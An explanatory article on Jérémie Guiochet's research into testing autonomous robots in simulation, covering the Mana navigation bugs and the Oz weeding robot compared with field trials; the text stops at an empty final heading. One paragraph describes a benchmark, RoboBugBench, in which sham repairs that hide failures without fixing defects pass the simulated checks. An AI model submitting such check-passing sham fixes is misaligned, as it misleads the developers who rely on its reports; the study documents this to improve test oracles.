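# Jérémie Guiochet's work on testing autonomous robots in simulation

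## Why field trials are not enough to validate an autonomous robot

An autonomous robot chooses its own actions during a task, in surroundings its designers have not seen in advance. Before a company sells one, someone has to check that its software behaves acceptably, usually by taking the robot outdoors and watching it work. Jérémie Guiochet, a professor of computer science at the University of Toulouse, studies what engineers can learn by also running the same software in simulation.

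Guiochet received his doctorate from INSA Toulouse in 2003 and does his research at LAAS-CNRS, a Toulouse laboratory that belongs to CNRS, the French national research organisation. He has done most of his work on testing with Hélène Waeselynck, a senior CNRS researcher. According to her LAAS-CNRS biography, she wrote her thesis on the statistical testing of safety-critical software, worked on validating railway systems, and joined the laboratory in 1996. Félix Ingrand, another co-author, took part in the earliest of the robot studies. Their research group, long known as TSF, merged with two others in July 2024 to form a team called TRUST. In her lecture slides, *Les mondes virtuels*, Waeselynck presents testing, which removes faults from the software, alongside two other parts of the group's work. These are hazard analysis, which is meant to identify dangerous situations in advance, and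 runtime safety monitors, which watch a working robot and intervene before it reaches a catastrophic state.

### The terms, with a weeding robot as the example

Suppose a company builds a robot that drives between rows of leeks and pulls out the weeds. In field testing, the engineers put the robot in a real field and watch what it does. In simulation-based testing, they run its software in a virtual field, where they can repeat and vary a mission without physical risk.

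Guiochet's group mostly works with software-in-the-loop simulation, in which the real control software runs while a simulator replaces the sensors, the motors and the field. The simulator computes what the robot's laser scanner would measure from its current position. The software reads those measurements and sends back wheel speeds, the simulator moves the virtual robot accordingly, and the cycle repeats. Fidelity is how closely the simulator reproduces real physics and real sensor data. A low-fidelity simulator might give the wheels perfect grip on ground where real wheels would slip.

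A test case consists of a virtual world and a mission for the robot. For example, the world might be three rows of leeks on slightly bumpy ground, and the mission might be to weed both gaps and stop. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, follows the international software-testing standards and also includes the expected outcome in the test case. Guiochet's group keeps it separate, in the test oracle, which is the procedure that decides whether the robot's behaviour passes or fails. This separation is practical because nobody can write an expected trajectory for every world when a program generates them. The oracle instead checks rules that should hold in all the worlds, such as that the robot never hits a plant or leaves the field.

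Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues (2019) point out in *Testing an agriculture robot in virtual crop fields* that an autonomous system is allowed not to succeed, so a failed mission does not necessarily mean a failed test. If a crate blocks the row and the leek-weeding robot stops and reports it, the weeds are still there but the software has behaved properly.

The last term is non-determinism, which means that the same software can behave differently each time the same test case is run. *Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation* (Robert, Guiochet and Waeselynck, 2020) describes tests that can pass on one run and fail on another with the same world and mission. This can be caused by the decision algorithms or by the timing of the many programs that run at once inside a robot. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the robot works correctly, whether the run takes place in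 the field or in simulation.

### What field trials cannot reach

On his LAAS-CNRS homepage, Guiochet asks how to test an autonomous system when it has infinitely many possible inputs and nobody can run the hazardous scenarios.

Most ordinary programs accept more inputs than anyone could try, so testers use the specification to divide the inputs into classes and try a few from each. This is harder for a robot, whose inputs are whole worlds. Robert, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2020), in *The virtual lands of Oz*, call the set of relevant worlds and missions "infinite and difficult to characterize". No document lists every way in which a leek field can vary, for example. A team that tests in the two or three fields it has access to will cover part of the set but have no good way of knowing which part.

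Danger also limits what field trials can cover. Robert and colleagues write that engineers must avoid dangerous tests as far as possible, or stop them before the robot harms itself, people or property. When engineers stop a test, they don't find out what the software would have done next. They can replace people with dummies, which helps with collisions, but the robot and its surroundings are still at risk. Field trials therefore provide the least evidence about the situations in which a failure would matter most.

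Field tests are also expensive. In his 2021 talk *Testing Autonomous Systems in Simulation*, Guiochet describes them as resource-intensive and limited to few test cases. Waeselynck and colleagues report that one test campaign at Naïo Technologies, a Toulouse company that makes weeding robots, consisted of five half-day field sessions, each with one to two hours of actual testing. The company therefore had to judge a robot meant for many farms from five to ten hours of testing.

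Field trials of a farm robot also depend on the season. Robert and colleagues give the example of a crop field, where the weeds and crops in January do not resemble those in May. A developer who changes the software in winter cannot try it on a summer field for months.

Rare situations, which need not be dangerous, are also hard to test in the field. Waeselynck attributes this to testers' limited control over what happens there. For example, a certain combination of slope, light and missing plants may occur on only one farm in a hundred, and a team can spend a whole season without encountering it. If the robot does fail in those conditions, the team may be unable to recreate them to check a repair. *Simulation-based testing to improve safety of autonomous robots*, a summary of related experimental work, lists the small number of reproducible scenarios among the drawbacks of field testing.

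These reasons are not equally strong. Cost and season are practical limits that a company with enough money and patience could largely overcome. But using a real passer-by to find out whether a robot will stop is unacceptable whatever the budget. Trials on any number of farms would also cover only part of an infinite set of possible situations, though this is true of every kind of testing, including simulation.

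### Eight days in Mayotte

The group mostly states these reasons briefly, as premises. *Testing an Underwater Robot Executing Transect Missions in Mayotte* (Hereau, Godary-Dejean and colleagues, 2020) gives a better idea of what field trials involve. It describes a campaign, in which Guiochet took part, that tested a prototype underwater robot in the lagoon of Mayotte, a French island in the Indian Ocean, in early 2019. The team wanted to know whether the robot could perform a transect, a survey in which it travels 50 metres along an imaginary straight line while its cameras film fish and seabed for marine biologists. They logged 108 transects in eight days.

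Each trial required a boat, an operator, a 200-metre cable between the boat and the robot, and a positioning system that combined surface GPS with underwater acoustic signals. The team worked only in daylight because the robot's front camera needed light, and even then the water was sometimes too murky for the camera to be usable.

Hereau and colleagues wrote down 20 properties for the oracle. For example, the robot had to stay within 3 metres of the line, film at least 70% of the intended volume of water, and never lose contact with the operator's computer for more than 3 seconds. They could evaluate only 16 properties because the logs lacked the data for the other four, which included the checks for water leaks and low battery voltage.

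Even the remaining properties were hard to judge, since most of them depend on knowing where the robot is. GPS does not work under water, and the acoustic system was erratic. During one transect, two consecutive readings taken ten seconds apart showed the robot moving 19 metres, although at its estimated speed it should have moved about three. For an independent check, the team laid a rope on the seabed along the intended line, filmed the robot from outside, and compared its position over the rope with the software's estimate. Hereau and colleagues call this method largely imprecise, though it did expose some anomalies.

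The robot strayed too far from the line in 72.9% of the runs in which the team could evaluate this. The success rate depended on the definition of success. The robot finished properly at the end point in 33.3% of all transects, but only 18.5% produced the video coverage the biologists had asked for.

The communication failures affected 37% of runs, and nobody had planned for their cause. When the resettable fuse protecting the battery cut the power, the communication software crashed and did not restart after the power returned.

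This robot was a first prototype with cheap sensors, tested in a harsher place than a vegetable field, so its success rates can't be generalised to other robots. The labour behind each run and the difficulty of establishing what the robot did are more general problems. The fuse problem, however, is a reason to run field trials. A simulator contains only what its makers thought to model, and a team that had not foreseen the interaction between the fuse and the communication protocol would probably not have included it in a simulated lagoon.

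### How much a clean record proves

Suppose instead that the trials go perfectly. The following calculation, an illustration that does not come from Guiochet's group, estimates how much the company has learned from them.

If a robot has the same probability p of failing each mission, and the missions are independent, the probability of n missions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is about 14% after 20 missions without a failure and about 0.6% after 500. So after 20 such missions, the company still cannot rule out a robot that fails roughly one mission in seven.

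Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, explain that 95% confidence in such a bound, in the classical sense, means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean record of that length would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound. The bound also assumes a constant failure rate, which suits an unchanging machine in statistically unchanging conditions, but developers keep changing their software. It applies only to the kind of mission sampled, so twenty missions in dry fields in May give no bound for wet fields in January.

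Lowering the bound to one failure in a thousand missions takes 2,995 missions without a failure. At the Mayotte pace of 13 or 14 missions a day, that would take about 220 days at sea. For cars, Zhao and colleagues cite a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which implies that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States.

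Zhao and colleagues' method lets an assessor count evidence from before the road tests. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles of road testing, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. They mention simulation as one possible source of that earlier confidence. Virtual and real tests might support each other in this way, but the result would depend heavily on whether the simulation justified the confidence.

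In simulation, 500 missions without a failure give the same 0.6% bound, and it holds only for the worlds that the generator produces and for the robot as the simulator models it. It is easy to run 50,000 virtual missions instead, which shrinks the bound accordingly, but extra runs will never include a type of soil that the generator cannot make. Simulation is therefore better for finding faults than for certifying their absence, and Waeselynck classes virtual testing as fault removal. When engineers trace a virtual test failure to the robot's code, they have found a real fault to repair, whereas a pass supports a much weaker conclusion.

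### Simulation as a complement

The group still considers field trials necessary. In her slides comparing real and virtual tests, Waeselynck first calls field experiments "incontournables" (indispensable), then lists their cost, risk and limited control. She credits virtual tests with lower cost, no risk and a wide range of situations, but notes that virtual is not real. Her stated aim is to reduce the burden of field experiments. Hereau and colleagues likewise insist that underwater robots need assessment in the real, uncertain environment as well as in simulation and swimming pools. *Simulation-based testing to improve safety of autonomous robots* describes the role of virtual tests as "pre-validation", which means finding and fixing faults before the robot goes into the field.

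Chur and colleagues likewise report that simulation is cheaper and faster than real-world testing but less realistic, since simulators poorly reproduce things such as friction, material deformation and sensor noise. Of the 59 papers they classified under test environments, 43 dealt with simulation and 13 with the real world.

Guiochet's 2021 talk names four difficulties of testing in simulation. One is generating the worlds and missions. Building virtual fields by hand is tedious, and random choices easily produce fields that make no sense. The group later wrote a tool called TAF for this problem. Another difficulty is choosing which worlds to run, since testers cannot run them all. Guiochet mentions a search guided by a measure such as the robot's distance to the crops, and a scheme in which every pair of parameter values occurs in at least one test.

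Another difficulty is judging the robot's behaviour. A robot perceives, decides and acts continuously, and there is usually no reference answer to compare its decisions with. Many testers only check for collisions, so they miss faults such as a robot weeding the wrong row without hitting anything. The group's comparison of virtual and field tests on Oz, one of Naïo's weeding robots, depended heavily on a wider set of checks.

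The virtual world still differs from the real one. Car manufacturers can buy dedicated simulators with detailed models of vehicles, sensors and traffic. Robert and colleagues observe that makers of other robots have to build their own models on general-purpose platforms, and the fidelity of those models depends on the development time and computing power available. Guiochet asks how much fidelity a given testing objective requires, and whether simulation can find all bugs. The group had already looked for part of the answer in the history of Mana, an experimental all-terrain robot at LAAS-CNRS with 33 documented bugs in its navigation software.

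## The Mana robot: can real navigation bugs be reproduced in simulation?

Mana is a four-wheeled robot that researchers at LAAS-CNRS use for outdoor experiments. An operator gives it the coordinates of a destination, and it has to get there without an existing map of the terrain. One software module builds a 3D map from laser measurements as the robot moves, another estimates the robot's position, and a third, called P3D, plans the path.

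P3D follows the same principles as GESTALT, a NASA algorithm for Mars rovers. It projects a fixed number of arc-shaped paths from the robot's position onto the map and places points along each arc. At each point, it calculates the risk to the robot from the slope and obstacles. It then picks the arc that best balances risk against progress toward the destination. P3D treats ground that the laser has not yet measured as infinitely risky, since there could be a hole in it.

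This method looks only a short distance ahead. If obstacles form a U around the robot, every way out may lead away from the destination, and the robot will either stop and report an error or circle inside the U indefinitely. The developers know about and accept this behaviour, which later made it harder to say what counts as a failure.

### Controlling how hard a mission is

Thierry Sotiropoulos, a doctoral student of Guiochet, Ingrand and Waeselynck, built a platform for testing this software in MORSE, an open-source robot simulator based on a game engine. The four published their first results in 2016 as *Virtual Worlds for Testing Robot Navigation*. Sotiropoulos's doctoral thesis, *Test aléatoire de la navigation de robots dans des mondes virtuels* (2018), describes the experiments in detail.

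The platform was a software-in-the-loop simulation. The three navigation modules ran unchanged, and MORSE replaced the laser, the position sensor and the wheel controller. Physical fidelity was low because the virtual robot had no inertia, could not slip, and moved at exactly the speed P3D commanded.

Sotiropoulos first wrote a world model, a structured list of the elements a test world may contain, their parameters and the constraints between them. His worlds had ground of adjustable roughness, with trees or buildings covering a chosen percentage of the surface. A program placed these obstacles at random, without overlaps, and kept the start and the destination clear. The trees were plain blocks, because realistic ones slowed MORSE down badly and Mana's laser only picks up general shapes.

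A tester might want to avoid worlds that no robot could cross, or might want hard worlds that stress the software. Either way, the tester needs to know how difficult a world each parameter setting produces, which is hard to predict because placement is random. Sotiropoulos therefore measured how difficulty varied with the settings. In each mission, the robot had to cross a 100 by 100 metre square diagonally, about 140 metres. For each setting he generated five worlds and ran the mission five times in each, for a total of 2,345 runs and about 112 hours of simulation.

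He measured the percentage of successful runs and, for those runs, the median duration and median tortuosity. Tortuosity is the average change in the robot's heading from one recorded position to the next, so it is zero for a straight drive and high for a path full of detours. Settings with less than 25% success counted as very hard. A clustering algorithm split the rest into two groups, and the group containing the flat, empty world counted as easy.

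Difficulty generally rose with obstruction and roughness, but the percentage of obstruction alone was a poor way to control it. With trees one metre wide, missions were easy up to 5% obstruction and very hard above 7%. With buildings nine metres wide, missions were still easy at 8%, and no setting was very hard even at 28%, the most the program could fit. On a map of this size, 8% obstruction means 800 trees or about ten buildings, and weaving between hundreds of small obstacles is much harder for the robot than driving around a few large ones. The thresholds are approximate because each setting had only five worlds.

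Repeated runs of the same mission in the same world diverged by several metres, sometimes tens of metres. This happened at every level of difficulty, in both successful and failed runs. P3D's choice of arc is deterministic, but the modules run concurrently, so a small delay can change the map that P3D works from and make the robot take a different route. Sotiropoulos compared the robot's position at the same moment in each run, so the measured divergence also includes differences in speed along the same route. Even so, in one world with 6% obstruction the five routes were clearly different, and the robot's choices determined whether it arrived. He concluded that testers have to judge a test case on several runs. They also can't plan for a moving obstacle to cross the robot's path, because they don't know where the robot will be.

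Sotiropoulos also studied how difficulty affected the detection of one fault. In an early version of the platform, P3D's configuration file listed the robot's size as 0.84 by 0.45 metres, but the simulated robot measured 1.14 by 0.67, so P3D planned paths that were too tight. After he corrected the mistake, the robot never collided with anything. When he put the mistake back, it collided 3.8 times on average in the easy tree settings, 9.8 times in the hard ones and 9.3 times in the very hard ones. Most of the easy building settings produced no collisions, so a tester who used only those could have missed the fault.

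### Thirty-three bugs from ten years of code

Sotiropoulos, Guiochet and colleagues (2017) checked whether a low-fidelity simulator could have revealed the bugs that developers met in the field with the Mana robot. For *Can Robot Navigation Bugs be Found in Simulation?*, they used the version history of Mana's software from 2005 to 2015, when LAAS researchers used the software for all their outdoor experiments and corrected it when something went wrong.

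They read all 356 commits (recorded changes to the code) for the three modules and P3D's library, and found 33 that corrected a bug. For each bug, they worked out what triggered it, what the robot would do as a result, and whether both could occur in MORSE. The analysis took six person-months. Where they could, they put the bugs back into the current software, one at a time, and ran a test case designed to trigger each one. They could not run the old versions because the developers had not archived all of them and had kept none of the configuration files.

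They reproduced 11 bugs in simulated runs, judged another 21 reproducible by analysis alone, and judged one impossible to reproduce in low fidelity.

Ten of the 21 were memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. A long enough mission would exhaust the memory in simulation as in the field, but standard programming tools find such errors more easily, so the team considered them out of scope. They also left out an array-indexing error, which could not cause a failure even on the real robot because the array happened to have spare memory after it. Four other bugs were in a function for turning on the spot that no longer existed in P3D. Three affected how the software processed a sensor format that MORSE did not offer. The last three concerned an error message that appeared only with unrealistic planner settings. In his thesis, Sotiropoulos counts these three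 as reproduced, which changes the totals to 14 reproduced and 18 by analysis.

The claim that 32 of 33 bugs are reproducible therefore rests partly on judgement, and partly on errors that have little to do with navigation. Without the leaks and the array error, 22 bugs remain, and by the 2017 count the team reproduced half of these in actual runs. For the bugs they could not reintroduce into the software, they checked their understanding with an engineer who had helped develop it.

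The exception also involved turning on the spot. To do this, Mana drives its left and right wheels in opposite directions, which makes the frame vibrate. The vibration disturbed the sensors, so the robot could lose track of its position and corrupt its map. To reproduce this, a simulator would have to model how the wheels grip the ground and how vibration travels through the frame. The developers eventually solved the problem by suspending mapping during such turns.

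Only one other bug required more realistic physics. It made the robot reach its destination too fast and brake hard, but a virtual robot without inertia stops instantly, so its final position looks normal. The team added inertia by having the simulated wheels drive the robot, and could then see it braking too late.

### A map error that needs a long mission

One bug made the mapping module write a wrong value for the robot's Y coordinate (its sideways position) into the map. The bug had no noticeable effect on short missions, or when the start and destination had the same Y value. On a long mission to a different Y value, the robot set off correctly, but the map gradually showed less of the ground around it. Eventually the robot veered off across flat, empty terrain and never reached its destination. It probably swerved because P3D gives unmeasured ground an infinite cost, which would have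 left the planner with fewer and fewer usable arcs.

Triggering this bug doesn't require complicated physics, but it does require a suitable mission. The diagonal missions of 2016 were long and had different Y values, so they would probably have triggered it. They would not have triggered several others, because Sotiropoulos had kept the start and destination fixed and varied only the world. Some bugs appeared only with a destination behind the robot, several destinations in sequence, or a mission that an operator cancelled and replaced. One occurred only if a new destination arrived while the robot was still turning towards the previous one.

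The simulated worlds also lacked terrain needed to trigger some bugs. One bug made P3D choose an arc that crossed unmeasured ground, but the worlds contained shallow dips and no deep holes, which the laser cannot see into. Another required a dead end around the destination, which the generator could not produce because it kept that area clear. Dead ends elsewhere did appear by chance, but they had to be narrow enough to stop the robot instead of letting it circle. Sotiropoulos takes this as a reason to keep some randomness in world generation, since a tester would be unlikely to think of the right width.

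Seven of the 33 bugs needed no special conditions at all. A straight drive over flat ground was enough to reveal them.

### Deciding whether a run has failed

The test oracle for the 2016 missions counted only collisions as failures, so it would not have reported the map error even if a mission had triggered it. Counting every failed mission as a failed test would not have worked either, because the random obstacles might have made a mission impossible, and the developers accepted that the robot could stop or circle in a dead end.

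Sotiropoulos and colleagues instead recommended many small checks, each on one simple property. They derived five kinds of check from the failures in Mana's history, and the group later used the same five on the weeding robot Oz.

| Kind of check | Example of a rule | Failure that it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Mission phases | The robot faces its destination at the end of the starting phase | The robot sets off in the wrong direction |
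| Movement limits | A turn on the spot never exceeds 180 degrees | The robot spins endlessly |
| Catastrophic events | The robot never hits an obstacle or falls into a hole | The robot drives into a hole |
| Error reports | The robot stops as soon as it reports an error | The robot keeps moving after the error |
| Perception | Unknown areas of the map stay below a set limit | The map deteriorates and the robot wanders off |

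The platform already recorded all the data these checks need except the speed commands sent to the wheels, which would show sudden jerks.

Some faults would still get past all five kinds, such as one that makes the robot take needlessly long routes. To catch these, Sotiropoulos suggests reusing the difficulty levels. If a world that was easy for the previous version of the software becomes hard for the new one, the developers have probably introduced a bug.

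The recorded data limits what any set of checks can detect. Tuzikov (2026) found this in *RoboBugBench*, which uses 33 real defects from another navigation system to test AI models that repair robot software. Simulated missions decide whether a repair works. Tuzikov wrote 11 sham repairs that hid the failure without correcting the defect, and the checks accepted all of them. A statistical comparison of the same runs caught four of the sham repairs and rejected none of the five correct ones. But if a sham repair and a real one leave identical data, no rule applied to that data can tell them apart.

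### How far the result carries

The Mana sample contains only bugs already found, mostly in informal field trials that covered few situations. It therefore probably over-represents easy bugs, and bugs that depend on subtle physics may still be in the code. Sotiropoulos acknowledges this and replies that simulation could still reveal many of the bugs that developers now find in the field. The reply is fair, but it supports a claim only about known bugs.

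The team also knew what each bug was before designing a test for it. They showed that simulation can reveal these bugs, which is easier than showing that a tester without that knowledge would have found them. They also reinserted the bugs one at a time, although faults can interact. In *RoboDx*, Dan (2026) describes a simulated robot with a speed limit deleted from its code. The deletion alone caused no failures in 21 test missions. A second fault, which made the robot steer too weakly, caused six failures alone and 16 when combined with the deletion. A fault like the missing speed limit could go unnoticed in a program like Mana's for years.

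Mana's code also comes from a single academic laboratory. A year after the Mana study, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University examined a much larger sample of bugs from ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software installed in more than a million drones and other vehicles. For *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018) searched more than 29,000 commits by keyword and checked the candidates by hand, which left 228 bugs. Only 10 needed physical hardware, 13 needed simultaneous events, and 22 depended on the surroundings, such as wind, although the team had expected most of the bugs to be impractical to reproduce in simulation. Many more, 81, appeared only with particular settings. Several of the Mana bugs also depended on settings, and Sotiropoulos recommends archiving configuration files with the code and repeating the tests whenever they change.

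In both studies, most of the bugs examined do not need elaborate physics to reproduce. But Timperley and colleagues classified their bugs mainly by reading the code changes and ran the faulty version only in some cases. They warn that ArduPilot has a fairly simple control design and that more complex robots may have bugs that are harder to reproduce. For many of the bugs, they could not tell whether developers had first found them in the field or in simulation. ArduPilot's developers routinely test in simulation, so some of the 228 bugs may be in the sample because a simulator revealed them. Mana's 33 bugs are a far smaller sample, but they came mostly from problems in field experiments, so they are better evidence on whether simulation can find the bugs that field trials find.

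## The Oz weeding robot: simulated tests compared with field tests

After the Mana study, Guiochet's group worked with Naïo Technologies on software whose faults, unlike Mana's, nobody knew in advance. Naïo field-tested a new version of the software for its weeding robot, Oz, while researchers at LAAS-CNRS tested it in simulation. The two sides then compared their findings, and Robert and colleagues published the results in 2020.

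Oz is 75 centimetres long, weighs 120 kilograms with its tools, and drives between rows of vegetables at 0.4 metres per second. It follows each row with a laser scanner. Red stakes mark the ends of the rows, and the robot uses two cameras to locate the stakes while it makes a U-turn into the next gap between rows. It also has to decide whether a gap is wide enough to need two passes. Bumpers stop the robot when it touches something, so it is unlikely to hurt anyone, but it can crush crops or drive out of the field onto a road.

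Naïo already had a software-in-the-loop simulator for Oz, built on Gazebo, a widely used robotics platform. Its engineers had first tried to model how the wheels behave on mud, stones and slippery ground, but a workstation with two four-core processors and 64 gigabytes of memory could not run that model even on a flat field with three short rows. They therefore simplified the model, using plain cylinders for the wheels and ground without friction. They considered the simplified version too unrealistic for serious testing, and usually ran a single virtual mission as a smoke test, a quick check that the software works at all, before taking the robot outdoors.

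The LAAS researchers used the same simplified simulator but ran hundreds of missions. They did not read the robot's source code, and they learned the field results only after analysing their own. This prevented them from designing tests around faults that Naïo had already found.

### Generating crop fields in two steps

Nobody had written down which fields and missions Oz should be able to handle, so the researchers and Naïo's engineers worked out a world model over several meetings. The first version had more than 30 parameters, and Naïo's engineers suggested simplifications that reduced it to 15. For example, they removed missing and misplaced stakes, which they thought would be too hard for the robot.

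According to the slides from Guiochet's 2021 talk, a field had one to three rows of leeks or cabbages, each 5 to 15 metres long, with gaps of 0.65 to 1.65 metres between them. Each plant had at most a 5% chance of being missing. Other parameters set the roughness of the ground, the density of the weeds and how far plants were out of line. A few described the mission, such as whether the robot started on the outer side of the field.

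In the first step, a program picked a random value for each parameter. The values had to be consistent. For example, a field with three rows needs two row spacings, and neighbouring rows must have nearly the same length. The researchers wrote these constraints as a formal grammar, so the program could check a list of values much as one checks a sentence against rules of syntax.

In the second step, the program built a field from those values. It used the roughness value to set the strength of a noise function, which produced a greyscale image, and the simulator used the shade of each pixel as the ground height at that point. To plant a row, the program calculated positions from the chosen density and alignment, left some empty, and placed ready-made 3D vegetables in the rest. Two fields with identical parameter values could therefore have different terrain and plants. A tester could specify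 rough ground and sparse cabbages without placing anything by hand. The group later developed this generator into TAF.

### Eight checks, five of which counted

Naïo's testers normally judged the robot by watching it, which is impractical for hundreds of runs, and there was no list of requirements from which to program a test oracle. The researchers and Naïo started from the five kinds of check that the group had derived from Mana's bugs, and agreed on eight rules for Oz.

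| Rule | Counted towards the verdict? | Runs that broke it, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| A U-turn takes five to seven manoeuvres | Yes | 0 |
| The robot keeps a reference distance from the plants | No | – |
| It weeds the rows in the right order | Yes | 70 |
| It stays below a maximum speed | No | – |
| It never hits a plant or a stake | Yes | 142 |
| It never leaves the field | Yes | 57 |
| It knows its own position to a set precision | No | – |
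| It stops within a set distance after reporting an error | Yes | 14 |

Naïo regarded Oz's distance from the plants as a matter of performance, as long as the robot hit nothing. Naïo also did not strictly require a precise position, because Oz steers by the plants and stakes it perceives. Checking whether Oz perceived them correctly would have been more useful, but the team judged the extra instrumentation too much work.

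In preliminary runs, the robot repeatedly broke the speed rule for a moment on downward slopes. The simulator left out engine braking, so the virtual robot rolled downhill faster than a real one would. These failures were spurious, meaning that they came from the simulator and would not occur in reality, and the researchers switched the rule off.

### What happened in 400 runs

The researchers generated 80 test cases and ran each one five times. A run took about three and a half minutes, and the whole campaign took about 24 hours. The robot failed in 192 of the 400 runs, or 48%.

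The robot passed all five runs in 32 of the 80 test cases and failed all five in 25. In the other 23 cases (29%), the verdict changed between runs. Naïo's smoke test had not revealed these problems, and the company had judged the software ready for the field. Because the robot always passed 32 of the cases, a single mission could easily miss a fault, even one that caused failures in most of the others.

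About 75% of the failing runs involved the U-turn. The robot often finished the turn at a bad angle, then entered the wrong row or ran into the plants at the start of the right one. At the edge of the field, it sometimes drove away from the crop before reporting an error and stopping.

The 48% figure includes 14 runs in which the robot stopped too late after reporting an error, because of a fault later found in the simulator's scripts. At least one of those runs also broke another rule, so the failure rate would still be at least about 45% if late stops were ignored. The figure also doesn't show how often Oz would fail on a farm, because the virtual ground was harder on the robot than real fields are. The simulated rows were also only 5 to 15 metres long, while real rows are typically more than 100 metres, so the robot spent much more of its time turning in simulation.

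### The nine issues

The researchers sorted the failing runs by hand and proposed four underlying problems: the U-turn, late stops, trouble following a row, and an occasional failure to notice where a row ended. The comparison with Naïo began about four months after the last of the five field sessions, by which time the company's engineers had already diagnosed most of the failures they had found. Clément Robert, the first author, spent a week at Naïo going through the field notes and replaying runs with the staff.

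The field operators had recorded 23 navigation failures. Together with the simulated failures, these led to a list of nine issues.

| Issue | Field tests | Simulation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor control of U-turns | Found (15 failures) | Found | Naïo redeveloped the function |
| Too little space allowed for U-turns | Missed | Found | Naïo revised the conditions of use |
| Wrong course after losing sight of a row | Found (4 failures) | Found | Naïo began studying alternatives |
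| One stake seen as two | Found (2 failures) | Missed | Naïo reworked the image processing |
| Poor alignment at the start of a row | Found (1 failure) | Found after the researchers rewrote a check | Naïo considered it minor |
| Skidding | Found (1 failure) | Missed | Naïo improved the handling of skids |
| End of a row not detected | Unclear | Unclear | No diagnosis |
| Late stop after an error | Not seen | Spurious | Bug in the simulator's scripts |
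| Excess speed downhill | Not seen | Spurious | No engine braking in the simulator |

The field and simulated tests agreed best on the U-turn. In the field, an operator who saw the robot entering a row at a bad angle stopped it before it hit anything, while in simulation nobody intervened and it collided. The simulations also showed effects that the field sessions had not, such as the robot returning to a row it had already weeded. Naïo's engineers tried several fixes between field sessions without success. They never found a specific fault and finally rewrote the U-turn function from scratch. Robert and colleagues argue that a wide range of examples is especially useful when the weakness is in the method itself rather than in a single line of code.

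The robot's reaction to losing track of a row was harder to match. When Oz can no longer detect the plants, it estimates the row's direction from its recent path. It follows that direction until it detects plants again or, after about three metres, reports an error. A wrong estimate can send it into the crop. In the field, this happened after a sensing problem and where many consecutive plants had failed to grow. In simulation, it happened when rough ground tilted the laser scanner so that its beams missed the plants, which the researchers and Naïo confirmed by replaying one run in detail. Missing plants never caused it in simulation, because the gaps in the generated rows were only two or three plants wide.

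The original oracle missed the alignment problem. In one field test, Oz had taken a long detour at the start of a row and left part of it unweeded. The researchers then rewrote the unused rule on distance from the plants to detect large or rapidly changing distances. With this rule, they found the same behaviour in the simulated runs, as well as runs in which the robot oscillated for four metres or weeded the wrong side of a gap for three metres. They could apply a new rule to old runs because the platform recorded the raw data during a run and analysed it afterwards.

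Only the simulated tests revealed that the software left too little room for U-turns. Oz was supposed to stay within 1.5 metres of the stakes and outer rows, but the oracle reported that some turns exceeded this limit by one or two centimetres. The oracle tracked only the robot's centre, so the body stuck out by tens of centimetres. Field operators did not measure the turns, so it is not known whether Oz also exceeded the limit in the field. Naïo confirmed the problem and decided to require more space around the crop, because tighter turns would have been even harder for the robot.

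Only the field tests revealed two issues that depend on details the simulator left out. First, visual flaws in real images sometimes made the robot see one stake as two and stop with an error. The simulated stakes stood out perfectly against a plain background, and when the researchers inspected every virtual run that ended with the same error, they found that the robot had actually entered the wrong row each time. Second, the real robot skidded and stopped too far outside the field. Simulating this requires a realistic model of wheels on soil. Adding visual flaws to the simulated images would be feasible, but Naïo had already tried a realistic wheel model and found it too slow.

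The end-of-row problem remained unexplained. It appeared in two simulated runs but in none of the five field sessions. Naïo later observed rare cases of the same behaviour on real robots, but without a diagnosis the team could not tell whether the cause was the same.

### Did simulation find most of the field issues?

Robert and colleagues conclude that the virtual tests revealed "most software issues found in the field". Excluding the undiagnosed problem, the field tests found five issues, and simulation found three of them. One of the three counts only because the researchers rewrote a check after learning what to look for, and without that change simulation would have found two of the five.

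The result looks stronger when one counts failures rather than issues. Waeselynck and colleagues calculate that the issues also found in simulation caused 20 of the 23 failures in the field (87%). Without the alignment problem, the share is still 83%. It is high mainly because the U-turn alone caused 15 failures. A summary on LAAS-CNRS's website, *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, describes a good match with most of the failures observed in the field, a claim that is better supported than the one about issues.

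The reasons for the misses matter more than the exact fraction because they need different fixes. The alignment failures were already in the recorded data, and a better check would have found them. The generated fields had no large gaps between plants, but a wider parameter range would add them. Only the skidding and the double vision came from the simulator's low fidelity. A company could therefore improve its virtual tests considerably without more realistic physics, but it would still need field trials to find problems like the skidding.

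The comparison has weaknesses. Naïo patched the software between field sessions, so the field tests did not all use the same version. The researchers could not review all 192 failing runs with the company, and some may have had unidentified causes, including further faults in the simulator. They designed the simulated tests without knowing the field results, but had to know them to decide which failures matched.

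### The cost of spurious failures

The late stops were spurious failures caused by the simulator's own code, which sometimes delayed the stop. They followed all three kinds of error that the robot reported during the tests, but it stopped correctly after the same kinds of error on 75 other occasions. The researchers therefore reasonably suspected a timing fault in the robot's software. If Naïo's engineers had trusted the test verdict, they could have spent days looking for a bug in Oz's software instead of the simulator's.

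The simulator was also difficult to maintain. An update to Gazebo broke it just before Robert's visit. Testing in simulation therefore took much more than the 24 hours of computing. People also had to build and repair the simulator, write the world model and the checks, and examine failures by hand.

When the study began, Naïo was trying to make its simulation as realistic as its computers allowed. It eventually replaced the Gazebo simulator with a much lighter one that it developed itself, which runs faster and is easier to maintain. This fits the advice of ETN-SAS, a European training network for research on safer autonomous systems, to match a simulator's physics and graphics to the purpose of the test, since unnecessary detail wastes computing time. Robert and colleagues caution, however, that a lighter simulator may leave more issues undiscovered until the field tests. Naïo also began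 to test more systematically, with a varied set of virtual missions instead of the usual single one.

### Repeating runs or varying worlds

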